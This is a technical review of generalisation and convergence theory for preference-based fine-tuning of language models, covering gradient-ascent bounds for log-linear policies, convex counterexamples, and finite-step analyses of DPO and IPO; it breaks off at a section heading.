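For GA, the rate follows from a budget. Let $s$ be the most that the gradient changes per unit of distance. Li and colleagues show that $s$ is at most $8RC^3 + C^2$, which is 25 in the example, and use a step size of $1/s$, or 0.04. Each step raises the empirical objective by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by $2s$. The objective always lies between $-3RC$ and $3RC$, so the total rise can't exceed $6RC$. After $T$ steps, the smallest gradient so far therefore satisfies

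$$\min_t \|\nabla J_S(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{12\,s\,RC}{T}.$$

With the example's constants the right-hand side is $900/T$, so a gradient of 0.003 takes up to $10^8$ steps.

This argument bounds an average over the run but doesn't bound the last step, so Li and colleagues analyse the iterate with the smallest full gradient instead of the last one. Finding that iterate takes little extra computation for GA, because the method already computes the full gradient at every step.

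For SGA, whose single-prompt gradients are noisy, Li and colleagues let the steps shrink as $1/(2s\sqrt{t})$. Over $T$ steps, the sum of the step sizes, which measures progress, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while the sum of their squares, which measures accumulated noise, grows only about as $\log T$. With high probability, the smallest squared gradient is then at most of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. They again analyse the iterate with the smallest full gradient. Finding it requires a pass over every prompt after every step, which SGA is meant to avoid. They acknowledge the extra computation and describe this choice of iterate as standard practice in the theory of non-convex optimisation.

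Applying Lemma 6 to the optimiser's output and an empirical optimum bounds the optimisation error. For the generalisation error, Li and colleagues compare the outputs of two runs on samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one prompt. Lemma 6 requires both outputs to have small gradients on the same sample. Swapping a prompt changes the gradient by at most $4RC^2/n$, which is 0.0012 for 10,000 prompts in the example. A setting with a small gradient on $S'$ therefore also has a small one on $S$, so the two outputs have similar objective values on every prompt, as uniform stability requires.

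Theorems 4 and 6 give the generalisation errors for GA and SGA, and Theorems 5 and 7 give the suboptimality gaps. For each method, the error and the gap are of the same order, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| | GA | SGA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gradient after $T$ steps | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Generalisation error and suboptimality gap | $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/8} + n^{-1/2}$ |
| Steps needed to match the optimum's rate | $n^2$ | $n^4$ |
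| The same for 10,000 prompts | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Single-prompt gradients in those steps | $10^{12}$ | $10^{16}$ |

Because of the square root in Lemma 6, each exponent in the second row is half the corresponding one in the first. Halving the part of the bound that depends on $T$ takes 16 times as many steps of GA and 256 times as many of SGA. By these bounds, SGA needs 10,000 times as much computation as GA, not counting the computation needed to find the smallest full gradient. But these are loose upper bounds, so they are not a good reason to stop using SGA.

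The proof of the SGA theorem also has a weak point. Li and colleagues define stability for a random procedure so that the same random draws must work for every pair of neighbouring samples at once. But their gradient bound holds with high probability for each sample separately, and they apply it to one pair without showing that the same draws work for all the others.

### Why longer training helps here

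Extra training steps never improve the stability bounds of Hardt and colleagues, but they do improve Li and colleagues' bound, because the two proofs track different things. Hardt and colleagues bound how far apart each step can push two runs. Their non-convex bound has to hold for any smooth objective with bounded gradients, so it can't use information about where the runs are heading. Two runs on an arbitrary non-convex surface might end in different valleys, and longer training gives them more time to reach them.

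For log-linear policies with a linear reward, every point with zero gradient is a global optimum, and all such points agree with $\theta^*$ in the covered directions. Li and colleagues can therefore ignore the intermediate steps and consider only how close each run gets to the optimum it is approaching. Longer runs get closer, which improves the stability bound until the terms in $n$ dominate.

The two results are compatible because both are upper bounds. A run of SGA on Li and colleagues' objective may satisfy both a bound that grows with $T$ and one that shrinks with $T$, in which case the smaller bound is more informative. The benefit of long training depends on having the exact reward. Long training brings the policy closer to $\theta^*$ only because the objective has its maximum there.

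### The last iterate converges too

Li and colleagues say that guarantees for the last iterate typically need stronger assumptions, such as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies a small shortfall from the optimum. They leave such guarantees outside their paper. Yet their appendix already contains almost everything needed for one. Substituting the gradient formula into the GA update gives

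$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = \big(I - \eta V_S(\theta_t)\big)(\theta_t - \theta^*).$$

They use this recursion only to show that the parameters stay bounded, but it also gives the speed of convergence. Split the error $\theta_t - \theta^*$ into a covered part $c_t$ and an uncovered part $v_t$. The matrix $V_S(\theta_t)$ changes as the policy changes, but its covered directions don't, because a log-linear policy never drives a response's probability to exactly zero if the reference policy allows that response. The matrix is also symmetric, so it maps covered vectors to covered vectors and uncovered vectors to zero. The two parts therefore evolve separately:

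$$c_{t+1} = \big(I - \eta V_S(\theta_t)\big)c_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t.$$

In the uncovered directions the parameters keep their starting values forever. In the covered directions, each step multiplies the length of the error by at most $1 - \eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue anywhere along the path. That number can't sink to zero. No step increases the distance to $\theta^*$, so the iterates stay inside a fixed ball, and a positive eigenvalue that varies continuously over a closed ball has a positive minimum. After $T$ steps,

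$$\|c_T\| \le (1-\eta\mu)^T\,\|c_0\|.$$

The covered error shrinks geometrically. With a step of 0.04 and $\mu = 0.01$, each step removes at least 0.04% of what remains, so the error falls a hundredfold within about 11,500 steps. Since it starts at 2 or less, it is then at most 0.02, and the second-order bound limits the resulting loss in score to 0.0002 on any prompt, apart from the residual. The published bound allowed a difference of 5.2 after $10^8$ steps.

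Including the residual gives a guarantee for the last iterate on every prompt:

$$f_{\theta^*}(x) - f_{\theta_T}(x) \le \frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{2}\Big(C(1-\eta\mu)^T + \varepsilon_n\Big)^2.$$

Averaging over prompts gives the same bound for the suboptimality gap, with no $n^{-1/2}$ in it. If $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$, as Li and colleagues assume, and $\mu$ does not shrink as prompts are added, the gap left after long training is of order $1/n^2$. The rate in Theorems 5 and 7 is slower because their proofs compare two averages, which introduces sampling error that a prompt-by-prompt comparison avoids.

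Related results in reinforcement learning theory make this fast convergence less surprising. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied policies with a separate parameter for every action in every state. They proved geometric convergence with exact gradients and an entropy penalty, which acts much like the KL penalty, and likened each update to a contraction whose strength depends on the current policy. Without the penalty, they proved that the shortfall after $t$ updates shrinks only like $1/t$ and that the method can do no better. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the geometric result to any constant step size below a fixed limit.

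*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) derives the same kind of gradient formula for log-linear policies and proves geometric convergence along the gradient flow, the idealised limit of infinitely small steps. It covers sequences of decisions, where the target $\theta^*$ moves as the policy changes. This makes it harder to prove that the parameters stay bounded, and the analysis requires features that span every direction or have another special structure. In Li and colleagues' setting the target is fixed, so boundedness can be proved in one line, and the uncovered directions do not impair convergence in the others.

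SGA behaves almost as well. For the prompt drawn at step $t$, the recursion is the same, with that prompt's own covariance matrix in place of the average:

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = \big(I - \eta_t V_{x_{i_t}}(\theta_t)\big)(\theta_t - \theta^*).$$

Because $\theta^*$ is optimal for every prompt, every single-example gradient is zero there. The gradient noise therefore shrinks as the policy improves, and the step size does not need to. Normally, SGA with a constant step size keeps fluctuating around the optimum, because the single-example gradients there average to zero but are not individually zero. With a constant step of 0.04 and the same $\mu$, the root-mean-square covered error falls a hundredfold in about 11,700 steps. Each SGA step uses one prompt, while a GA step uses all of them, so SGA now needs far less computation. Even with Li and colleagues' shrinking step sizes, about 130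 million steps would be enough, compared with the $10^{16}$ in the table.

This result depends heavily on the reward being exactly linear in the features. If it isn't, the best parameters for one prompt are generally not the best for another, so the single-prompt gradients are no longer all zero at the same point, and SGA with constant steps jitters instead of converging. The speed of convergence also depends on $\mu$, which can be tiny when the policy is nearly certain of its answers.

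### What the simulations tested

Li and colleagues checked their results in small numerical simulations, without a language model. Each prompt is a random vector with two possible responses. They build the responses' features by picking two directions at random from a fixed set of perpendicular ones and projecting the prompt vector onto each. The set has 24 directions in a 32-dimensional space in one setting, and 32 directions in a 38-dimensional space in the other. They train on 7 to 22 prompts and estimate the suboptimality gap on 15,000 new ones.

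They ran GA for $50n^2$ steps and SGA for $10n^4$, or about 24,000 and 2.3 million steps at $n = 22$. They report that the gap scales as $n^{-1/2}$ for the exact optimum and for both optimisers. In a smaller setting, with 14 directions and either 7 or 10 prompts, they report that the gap falls as the number of steps grows. They evaluated the parameters at the end of training or at the current step, so these experiments test the last iterate, which the theorems do not cover.

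They present the setup as a simulation of the feature coverage condition (their Assumption 5), but it doesn't satisfy that condition well. A prompt with two responses contributes one feature difference, so $n$ prompts cover at most $n$ directions. In the setting with 24 directions, the squared lengths of the uncovered parts of the 24 basis vectors add up to at least $24 - n$, so at least one vector has an uncovered part of length $\sqrt{1 - n/24}$ or more. For prompt vectors of length 1, the worst residual is at least 0.84 at $n = 7$ and 0.29 at $n = 22$.

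Those are only lower limits. If no training prompt uses a given direction, that direction is uncovered and the worst residual is 1. Seven prompts use at most 14 of the 24 directions, so at $n = 7$ at least one is always unused. With 22 prompts, three or four are still unused on average. In most samples, then, the worst residual stays at 1 over the range that Li and colleagues tested, instead of shrinking like $1/n$.

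The measured gap can fall anyway because it is an average over test prompts. The expected share of directions missing from the sample drops from 54% at $n = 7$ to 15% at $n = 22$, so fewer test prompts involve a missing direction. This suggests that the average score depends on average coverage, and that a condition on the worst feature vector is stricter than necessary. The simulations give little support to the particular exponent, though. Between 7 and 22 prompts, $n^{-1/2}$ falls only from 0.38 to 0.21, and other curves also look nearly straight over such a short range. Once the sample covers all 24 directions, every empirical optimum gives the best policy on every prompt and the gap is exactly zero.

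Li and colleagues also ran a separate simulation without an optimiser. They drew prompts from 20 perpendicular directions, one of them rare, and counted how often a sample contained all 20 across 10,000 trials. Samples needed more prompts to cover every direction when the rare one was rarer, as their theory predicts.

### What the step from optimum to iterate required

- **Exact gradients over responses.** Both methods use the true reward and average over all possible responses to a prompt. The only randomness in SGA is the choice of prompt.
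- **One setting that is best for every prompt.** This follows from the linear reward and the matching log-linear policy. It rules out poor stationary points and makes the noise in SGA vanish at $\theta^*$.
- **Bounded parameters and limited steps.** The start and $\theta^*$ must have bounded length, and the step size can't exceed a limit set by the smoothness of the objective.
- **Eigenvalues away from zero along the way.** For an exact optimum, only the eigenvalues at the optima matter. For an iterate, those at the point where the optimiser stops matter as well, and the contraction argument needs them along the whole path.
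- **Feature coverage.** Extra steps can't repair a direction that the training prompts never cover.
- **The iterate with the smallest full gradient.** Theorems 4 to 7 need this choice. The contraction argument does without it.
- **Random draws that work for all samples at once.** Only the SGA theorems need this, and the published proof doesn't establish it.

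## When do the optimum and the iterates generalise differently?

In Li and colleagues' setting, the empirical optimum and the iterates both generalise because one parameter setting is best for every prompt, and gradient ascent moves towards it in every direction that the training prompts cover. In other problems, including some convex ones, either can generalise well while the other fails.

The standard examples come from stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each data point is a convex function of the parameters, gradients have bounded length, and the parameters stay within a ball of radius 1. These problems minimise a loss, so the suboptimality gap is the amount by which the population loss exceeds its minimum.

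### A bad optimum with good iterates

Suppose that each example $z$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones, settled by fair coin flips, and that the loss is

$$\ell(w; z) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} z(k)\, w(k)^2.$$

The population loss is half the squared length of $w$, so it is lowest at $w = 0$. But with 10 examples and 10,000 coordinates, about ten coordinates are zero in every example. Changing one of these coordinates of $w$ from 0 to 1 leaves the training loss at zero but raises the population loss to 0.5.

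*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) traces this construction to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2010). So far the construction shows only that some empirical optima generalise badly. Zero is also an optimum, and gradient descent that starts there never moves.

Adding a tiny term, $\gamma\sum_k (w(k)-1)^2$ with $\gamma = 10^{-6}$, to the training loss makes the bad optimum the only one. In a coordinate where a fraction $p$ of the training examples have a one, the loss is lowest at $\gamma/(\gamma+p)$. This is at most 0.00001 for a coordinate that appears in the sample, and 1 for an unseen coordinate, where $p = 0$. At the optimum, the ten or so unseen coordinates are about 0.32 each, because the ball constraint keeps them from reaching 1, and the suboptimality gap is about 0.5.

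Gradient descent with steps of 0.1 takes nearly two million steps to reach the optimum. After 10,000 steps, each unseen coordinate has reached only 0.002, and the gap is about 0.00002. One-pass SGD, which uses each example once, takes ten steps and stays even closer to zero. So the iterates generalise very well for a long time, even though the optimum they are heading for does not generalise well.

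This example needs more than $2^n$ parameters for $n$ examples, which is far too many for any realistic $n$. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the number to $6n$. In $d$ dimensions, there is a set of $2^{d/6}$ directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. In Feldman's construction, each example contains a random half of these directions, and its loss is either 1/2 or the largest inner product of the parameters with any direction it contains, whichever is greater. With at most $d/6$ examples, there is a better than even chance that some direction is missing from all of them. Parameters that point along this direction have a training loss of 1/2, the minimum, but a population loss of 3/4. So 60,000 parameters are enough for an optimum on 10,000 examples to generalise badly. By contrast, one-pass SGD with steps of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ has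 an expected gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension.

Feldman's problem still has a good optimum at zero, which a sensible method would find. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a problem that also has $6n$ parameters but whose optimum is unique. With probability at least 1/2, every parameter setting whose training loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has a gap that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

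Their loss is even strongly convex, with curvature $\lambda = n^{-3/2}$, or $10^{-6}$ for 10,000 examples. Strong convexity therefore helps only if the curvature is large enough. For $\lambda$ between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$, they prove that the gap can be as large as order $1/(\lambda n^{3/2})$, while the classical stability argument gives an upper bound of order $1/(\lambda n)$. At $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and 10,000 examples, the worst-case gap is therefore somewhere between 0.01 and 1, ignoring constants.

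An unseen coordinate corresponds to an uncovered direction in Li and colleagues' theorems, which rule out such directions by assuming feature coverage. Without that assumption, gradient ascent would still leave an uncovered direction at its starting value, while an arbitrary empirical optimum could have any value there.

### A good optimum with bad iterates

The optimum can also generalise better than the iterates. If we add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ to the training loss, the exact minimum of the penalised loss has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the original problem. But Amir and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the same loss can have a gap of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt{T}) + \lambda$ after $T$ steps. With $n = 10{,}000$ examples, this gap is of order 1 after 10,000 steps and takes about $10^8$ steps to fall to order 0.01.

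The iterates can have nearly minimal training loss while their parameters are still far from the optimum. If the penalised loss is $\Delta$ above its minimum, curvature guarantees only that the parameters are within $\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$ of the optimum. After 10,000 steps, $\Delta$ is of order $1/(\lambda T) = 0.01$, which allows a distance of about 1.4, more than the radius of the ball.

A kink in the loss drives the iterates away. Amir and colleagues start from an instability that Bassily and colleagues (2020) found in the function $\max\{0, \max_k w(k)\}$, whose gradient involves only the largest positive coordinate. Suppose a rare example nudges every coordinate slightly above zero. Gradient descent then lowers one coordinate after another by $\eta$, and after $T$ steps it is $\eta\sqrt{T}$ from where it began, whereas without that example it never moves. Amir and colleagues arrange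 the nudge so that it affects only unseen coordinates, so the drift raises the population loss but not the training loss.

The same happens without a penalty, where the gap can be of order $\eta\sqrt{T} + 1/(\eta T)$. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best population loss, gradient descent needs order $1/\epsilon^4$ steps, while SGD needs order $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is $10^8$ steps compared with $10^4$, and each gradient descent step uses the whole dataset. One-pass SGD avoids this problem because each example it draws had no influence on the current parameters, so on average its step follows the gradient of the population loss.

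### Low population loss with a large generalisation error

One-pass SGD can do well on new examples but worse on the examples it trained on, the reverse of ordinary overfitting. Koren and colleagues (2022) proved that after training on $n$ examples with step size $\eta$, SGD's training loss can exceed the minimum by order $\eta\sqrt{n}$. With the usual step size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the training loss can stay well above the population loss however large $n$ is.

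Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reproduced the effect with a number of parameters close to linear in $n$. Each direction is very rare in the population, but there are so many that one is likely to appear in all of the first $n/16$ examples and in none of the later ones. SGD can drift in that direction during the later steps, which raises the loss on the early examples but hardly affects the loss on new ones.

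By the replacement argument, one-pass SGD can't have good uniform stability here. It still provably learns well, because every example is fresh when the method uses it.

That reason no longer applies after the first pass. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that from the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case gap is of order $\eta\sqrt{T} + 1/(\eta T)$, the same as for full gradient descent. In their construction, the parameters stay near zero during the first pass, while tiny changes in them record which examples have appeared. The loss then makes SGD move towards a direction that was in none of those examples. The result holds for any order of examples within each pass. For SGD that draws examples with replacement, it holds after about $n\log n$ steps, once every example has probably appeared.

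With a step size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, one extra pass can therefore raise the gap from order $1/\sqrt{n}$ to a constant. Smaller steps reduce the gap, but with the best step size for $K$ passes it is still of order $(Kn)^{-1/4}$, or about 0.08 for two passes over 10,000 examples. This shrinks so slowly with $K$ that returning to the one-pass rate takes about $n$ passes.

These results are about rates, and their constants are small. In the part of the proof that covers 34 or more passes, the guaranteed gap is about $\eta\sqrt{T}/24{,}000$, capped at $1/24{,}000$. The matching constant in Amir and colleagues' theorem is larger, with a cap of $1/48$. At 10,000 examples, neither proof guarantees a gap much above the roughly 0.01 expected from one-pass SGD anyway.

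### How much smoothness helps

A loss is smooth if its gradient changes at a bounded rate, so it has no kinks. For convex, smooth losses and small enough steps, the stability bounds of Hardt and colleagues apply to all three gradient methods. The table compares the two cases, where $L$ is the bound on gradient length.

| Effect | Worst case without smoothness | With smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Some empirical optima overfit (Feldman) | Gap of 1/4 for $n \le d/6$ | Gap of 1/128 |
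| Gradient descent overfits (Amir and colleagues) | Gap of order $\eta\sqrt{T} + 1/(\eta T)$ | Generalisation error at most $2L^2\eta T/n$ |
| One-pass SGD has a large generalisation error (Vansover-Hager and colleagues) | Order $\eta\sqrt{n}$ | At most $2L^2\eta$ |
| SGD overfits after the first pass (Vansover-Hager and colleagues) | Gap of order $\eta\sqrt{T} + 1/(\eta T)$ | Generalisation error at most $2L^2\eta$ per pass; exact rate of the gap unknown |

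Smoothness prevents the iterates from failing suddenly, but bad optima can still exist, and a long enough run can reach one. For long runs of gradient descent without smoothness, Burla and Livni give the best lower bound so far, showing that the generalisation error can be of order $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{3/2}}$. Earlier proofs that small steps don't prevent overfitting required exponentially long training.

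### DPO on pairs with one label

For log-linear policies, the DPO loss is convex and smooth, so kinks aren't a problem, but the loss may have no optimum. Let the margin $m$ be the difference in implied reward, $h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$, divided by $\beta$. This is how much training has raised the log-odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$. The DPO loss on the pair is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$, which no finite $m$ minimises.

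For a log-linear policy that starts at the reference, $m = \langle\theta, a\rangle$, where $a$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. If $a$ has length 1, each step of gradient descent adds $\eta\beta/(1+e^{\beta m})$ to the margin. Treating the steps as continuous gives a differential equation with an exact solution:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{\eta\beta}{1+e^{\beta m}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{\beta m} + \beta m = 1 + \eta\beta^2 t.$$

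For large $t$, the exponential dominates the left-hand side, so $m \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\eta\beta^2 t)$. The margin grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

In the summary example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the reference policy has odds of 2 to 3 for the preferred summary, and the best policy under the true reward has odds of about 5 to 1. With $\eta = 1$, gradient descent reaches those odds after about 11 steps, and the odds keep rising to about 350 to 1 after 100 steps, 40,000 to 1 after 1,000 steps and 4 million to 1 after 10,000.

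When labels conflict, the minimum is finite. If eight of ten people prefer $y_w$, the minimum lies at $\beta m = \log 4 \approx 1.4$. With few labels, though, labellers often agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer $y_w$, three labellers will all choose it about half the time.

With many pairs, the loss has no minimum if some direction in parameter space raises the margin on every pair at once. Such data are called separable. A policy with at least as many features as pairs can separate the pairs if their feature differences are linearly independent. Language models have far more parameters than their preference datasets have pairs, so something similar is likely for them.

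Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model requires its reward to be infinitely higher. The losing response then gets probability zero, however large the KL penalty's finite coefficient $\beta$ is.

In the one-pair example, $\beta$ still affects how fast the policy moves, but no longer determines where it ends up. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 610 steps with $\beta = 0.5$ and 22,000 with $\beta = 1$. Azar and colleagues add that RLHF is less exposed to this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum also assumes that an optimum exists.

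They tested this on problems with three possible responses and no prompt, training for 18,000 steps. When one response beat the other two, DPO's policy converged to always producing it, for every penalty strength they tried. When one response had never won a comparison, DPO drove its probability to zero. They consider the second case less disruptive but much more common in real data, because with many possible responses and few comparisons, some will probably never have won.

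Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, $\big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, which gives the margin a finite target. In the one-pair example the target is 1, which gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each gradient step removes a fixed fraction $2\eta$ of the remaining error. With $\eta = 0.1$, the margin has visibly stopped changing after 50 steps, so the stopping time hardly matters. In the three-response tests, IPO's policy stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

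IPO has its own drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO gives every pair the same target, whether the true preference is slight or overwhelming. The loss also controls only the ratio between two probabilities, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the probabilities themselves can still move far from the reference. Azar and colleagues show that if the data omit a response that the reference policy can produce, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, so the result again depends on the optimiser's path.

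### Where gradient descent drifts on separable data

With log-linear policies, DPO is logistic regression on the feature differences $a_i$. Soudry and colleagues (2018) showed that when the data are separable, gradient descent on such a loss makes the parameters grow without limit, roughly as $\log t$, while their direction converges. The limit is the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector $u$ that makes the smallest $\langle u, a_i\rangle$ as large as possible. This tendency to converge to one solution among many, when no term in the loss favours it, is called implicit bias.

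A pair with margin $m_i$ contributes to the gradient with a weight of about $e^{-\beta m_i}$. As the margins grow, the pairs with the smallest margins dominate the sum, so they largely determine each gradient descent update.

Two training pairs can show the effect. Suppose their feature differences are $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 2)$, with $\beta = 0.5$, $\eta = 1$ and a loss summed over both pairs. The first step goes in the direction $(1, 2)$, because the second pair has the longer feature difference. The maximum-margin direction is $(2, 1)$, which gives both pairs equal margins. On a new prompt whose two responses differ by $(1, -1)$, the policy shifts towards one response at first and, after about 18 steps, towards the other. Both training pairs have positive margins throughout, so the reversal cannot be detected from the training rankings.

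The parameters converge to the limiting direction extremely slowly. Their ratio should approach 2, but it is about 1.7 after 10,000 steps and 1.8 after a million. A real fine-tuning run stops long before converging, so the theorem describes the direction of drift better than the finished policy. A maximum margin also does not guarantee good behaviour on new prompts, because the margin depends on how the features are scaled.

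### When a guarantee carries over

A guarantee for the optimum can apply to the iterates only if the training loss attains its minimum at finite parameters. Exact, linear rewards ensure this in Li and colleagues' setting. DPO on separable pairs needs another way to ensure it, such as a bound on the parameters or IPO's squared loss. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, limit the margins directly in their analysis. Stopping early also keeps the margins finite, but they warn that validation loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop because it only loosely tracks response quality.

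The loss also needs enough curvature to turn a small training shortfall into a small distance. Suppose the optimum has uniform stability $\varepsilon$ and the loss has curvature $\mu$. If the optimiser stops within $\Delta$ of the minimum on each of two neighbouring samples, the stability of its output is at most

$$\varepsilon + 2L\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta}{\mu}}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, keeping the second term below $1/\sqrt{n}$ requires $\Delta$ to be about $10^{-6}$.

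The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (gradient-dominance) condition, $\frac{1}{2}\|\nabla F\|^2 \ge \mu(F - F^*)$, where $F$ is the training loss and $F^*$ its minimum, can replace curvature, but it guarantees only that the iterate is near some optimum. For the iterate and the optimum to generalise alike, the optima must also agree on new prompts, which feature coverage ensures in Li and colleagues' analysis. For a single DPO pair, the condition fails over unbounded parameters because, as $m$ grows, the excess loss $F - F^*$ shrinks like $e^{-\beta m}$ and the squared gradient like $e^{-2\beta m}$, so no fixed $\mu > 0$ satisfies the inequality. Nika and colleagues restrict log-linear policies to parameters of bounded length and use gradient dominance to prove that gradient descent on the DPO loss converges geometrically.

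Smoothness determines whether gradient descent can reach the required accuracy in a practical number of steps. If the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and $\mu = 0.1$, gradient descent reduces a shortfall of 1 to $10^{-6}$ in about 130 steps. For a strongly convex loss with kinks, the shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks only like $1/(\mu T)$, so the same accuracy takes about ten million steps, ignoring constants.

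Without useful curvature, the guarantee has to come from limiting training. For smooth convex losses, $\eta T$ must stay well below $n$, and for losses with kinks, $\eta\sqrt{T}$ must also be small. This guarantee applies to the iterates reached within these limits. It extends to the optimum only if the bound stays small however long training runs and the iterates converge to the optimum.

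## What do step-by-step analyses of DPO explain?

The DPO loss may have no optimum, so some theorists follow its updates from the first step rather than analysing an optimum. They study how an update on one preference pair changes the model's answers to another prompt. The size of the change depends on how similarly the model represents the two prompts. This dependence helps explain both useful generalisation and some of DPO's best-known failures.

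### How an update on one pair affects another

Im and Li (2024) worked out this effect for a simplified model in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, first posted in August 2024 as *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* and revised for NeurIPS 2025. In their theorems, each response is a single token (a word or part of one), and training changes only the last layer of the network. This layer is a matrix $W$ that turns the prompt's embedding $g(x)$ (the vector that represents the prompt in the model) into a score for every token.

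They track the reward margin $r$, the difference in implied reward between the two responses, which is $\beta$ times the margin $m$ in the one-pair example. Let $e_w$ and $e_l$ be vectors with a one in the position of the preferred or dispreferred token and zeros elsewhere, and let $W_0$ be the reference policy's matrix. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the normalising term cancels:

$$r_i = \beta\,(e_{w,i}-e_{l,i})^\top (W-W_0)\,g(x_i).$$

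The margin is linear in $W$, so the effect of all $N$ training pairs on the margin of pair $j$ has a simple form under gradient flow:

$$\tau\,\frac{dr_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\;\underbrace{(e_{w,j}-e_{l,j})^\top(e_{w,i}-e_{l,i})}_{\text{shared preference}}\;\underbrace{g(x_i)^\top g(x_j)}_{\text{embedding overlap}}.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the speed of training. The shared-preference factor is 2 if the two pairs prefer the same token over the same alternative, $-2$ if their preferences are opposite, and 0 if they have no token in common. The same equation holds for a new prompt, so training can affect prompts that nobody rated.

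Im and Li then assume that the prompts form clusters. Each of $K$ human values has one cluster of statements that express it and another of statements that contradict it. For risk aversion, the model should agree with "I prefer to play it safe" and disagree with "I enjoy taking large risks". The two clusters for value $i$ have centres $b + c_i$ and $b - c_i$, where $b$ is common to all prompts and the $c_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

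Suppose $b$ has length 0.5. Two statements from the same cluster have an overlap of about 1.25 and the same preference, so their combined factor is 2.5. Two statements from opposite clusters have an overlap of $-0.75$ and opposite preferences, so their combined factor is 1.5, which is also positive. Learning to reject risky statements therefore also helps the model endorse cautious ones. A statement about a different value contributes at most 0.25 in either direction if the pairs share one token, and nothing if they share none.

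### A bound after a finite number of steps

Im and Li follow training up to a time by which no margin can have exceeded $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Until then, every weight $\sigma(-r_i)$ stays between 1/4 and 1/2, so all the pairs keep contributing and the margins grow fairly steadily. The growth rate is proportional to $1/K$ because the loss averages over all the values and a pair's margin grows mostly from training on pairs that share its value. By the end of this period, every training margin is at least $\frac{\log 3}{40}$, or about 0.027.

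A new prompt from one of the clusters has nearly the same overlaps as the training prompts there, so its margin also grows. With $Q$ training pairs per cluster, the fraction of new pairs whose margin is not positive is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

For ten values, this bound exceeds 1 until $Q$ reaches about 730. It is 0.055 at 875, the number Im and Li give for near-zero error, and 0.0045 at 1,000. Reaching a bound of 0.05 takes about 995 pairs per cluster with 100 values, compared with 880 with ten. The data needed per value grows with the logarithm of the number of values, which Im and Li call a scaling law.

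The theorem doesn't really establish this law. It requires the standard deviation $v$ of the embeddings around their cluster centre, in each dimension, to be at most $1/(32\sqrt{Q})$, so the clusters must be tighter when there are more examples. A more general bound in the appendix treats $v$ and $Q$ separately, and it gets worse as $Q$ grows if $v$ is fixed. Clusters tight enough for 1,000 pairs would give a bound four times smaller with 500 pairs, provided the embeddings have few enough dimensions for the theorem to apply. The apparent benefit of more data therefore comes from assuming tighter clusters. An upper bound also can't show that the extra data is necessary.

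The theorem also guarantees nothing for ten values and $Q = 875$, because its stated minimum probability is then below zero. The minimum becomes positive only at about 160,000 pairs per cluster. A tighter formula in the appendix lowers this to about 3,200 when different values share tokens as widely as the theorem allows. Both figures ignore an unspecified constant. Real clusters are also much looser than the theorem assumes. With embeddings scaled to an average length of 1, Im and Li measured a mean squared distance from the cluster centre of 0.227, while the main theorem allows about 0.005.

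"Correct" has a weak meaning here too, since a pair counts as correct if the policy has moved towards the preferred response at all. With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 0.027 multiplies the odds by only 1.06. In the summary example, the odds of the better summary would rise from 0.67 to 0.70. The policy would still favour the worse summary, but the pair would count as correct under the theorem.

The equation for the margins is more useful than the bound because it is exact for this model and shows which training examples help a new prompt and which interfere. It also extends to other losses, such as IPO, with a different weight in place of $\sigma(-r_i)$. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* later extends the finite-step approach to mislabelled and uncertain preferences, and describes how generalisation declines as the noise increases.

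### What happened with real personas

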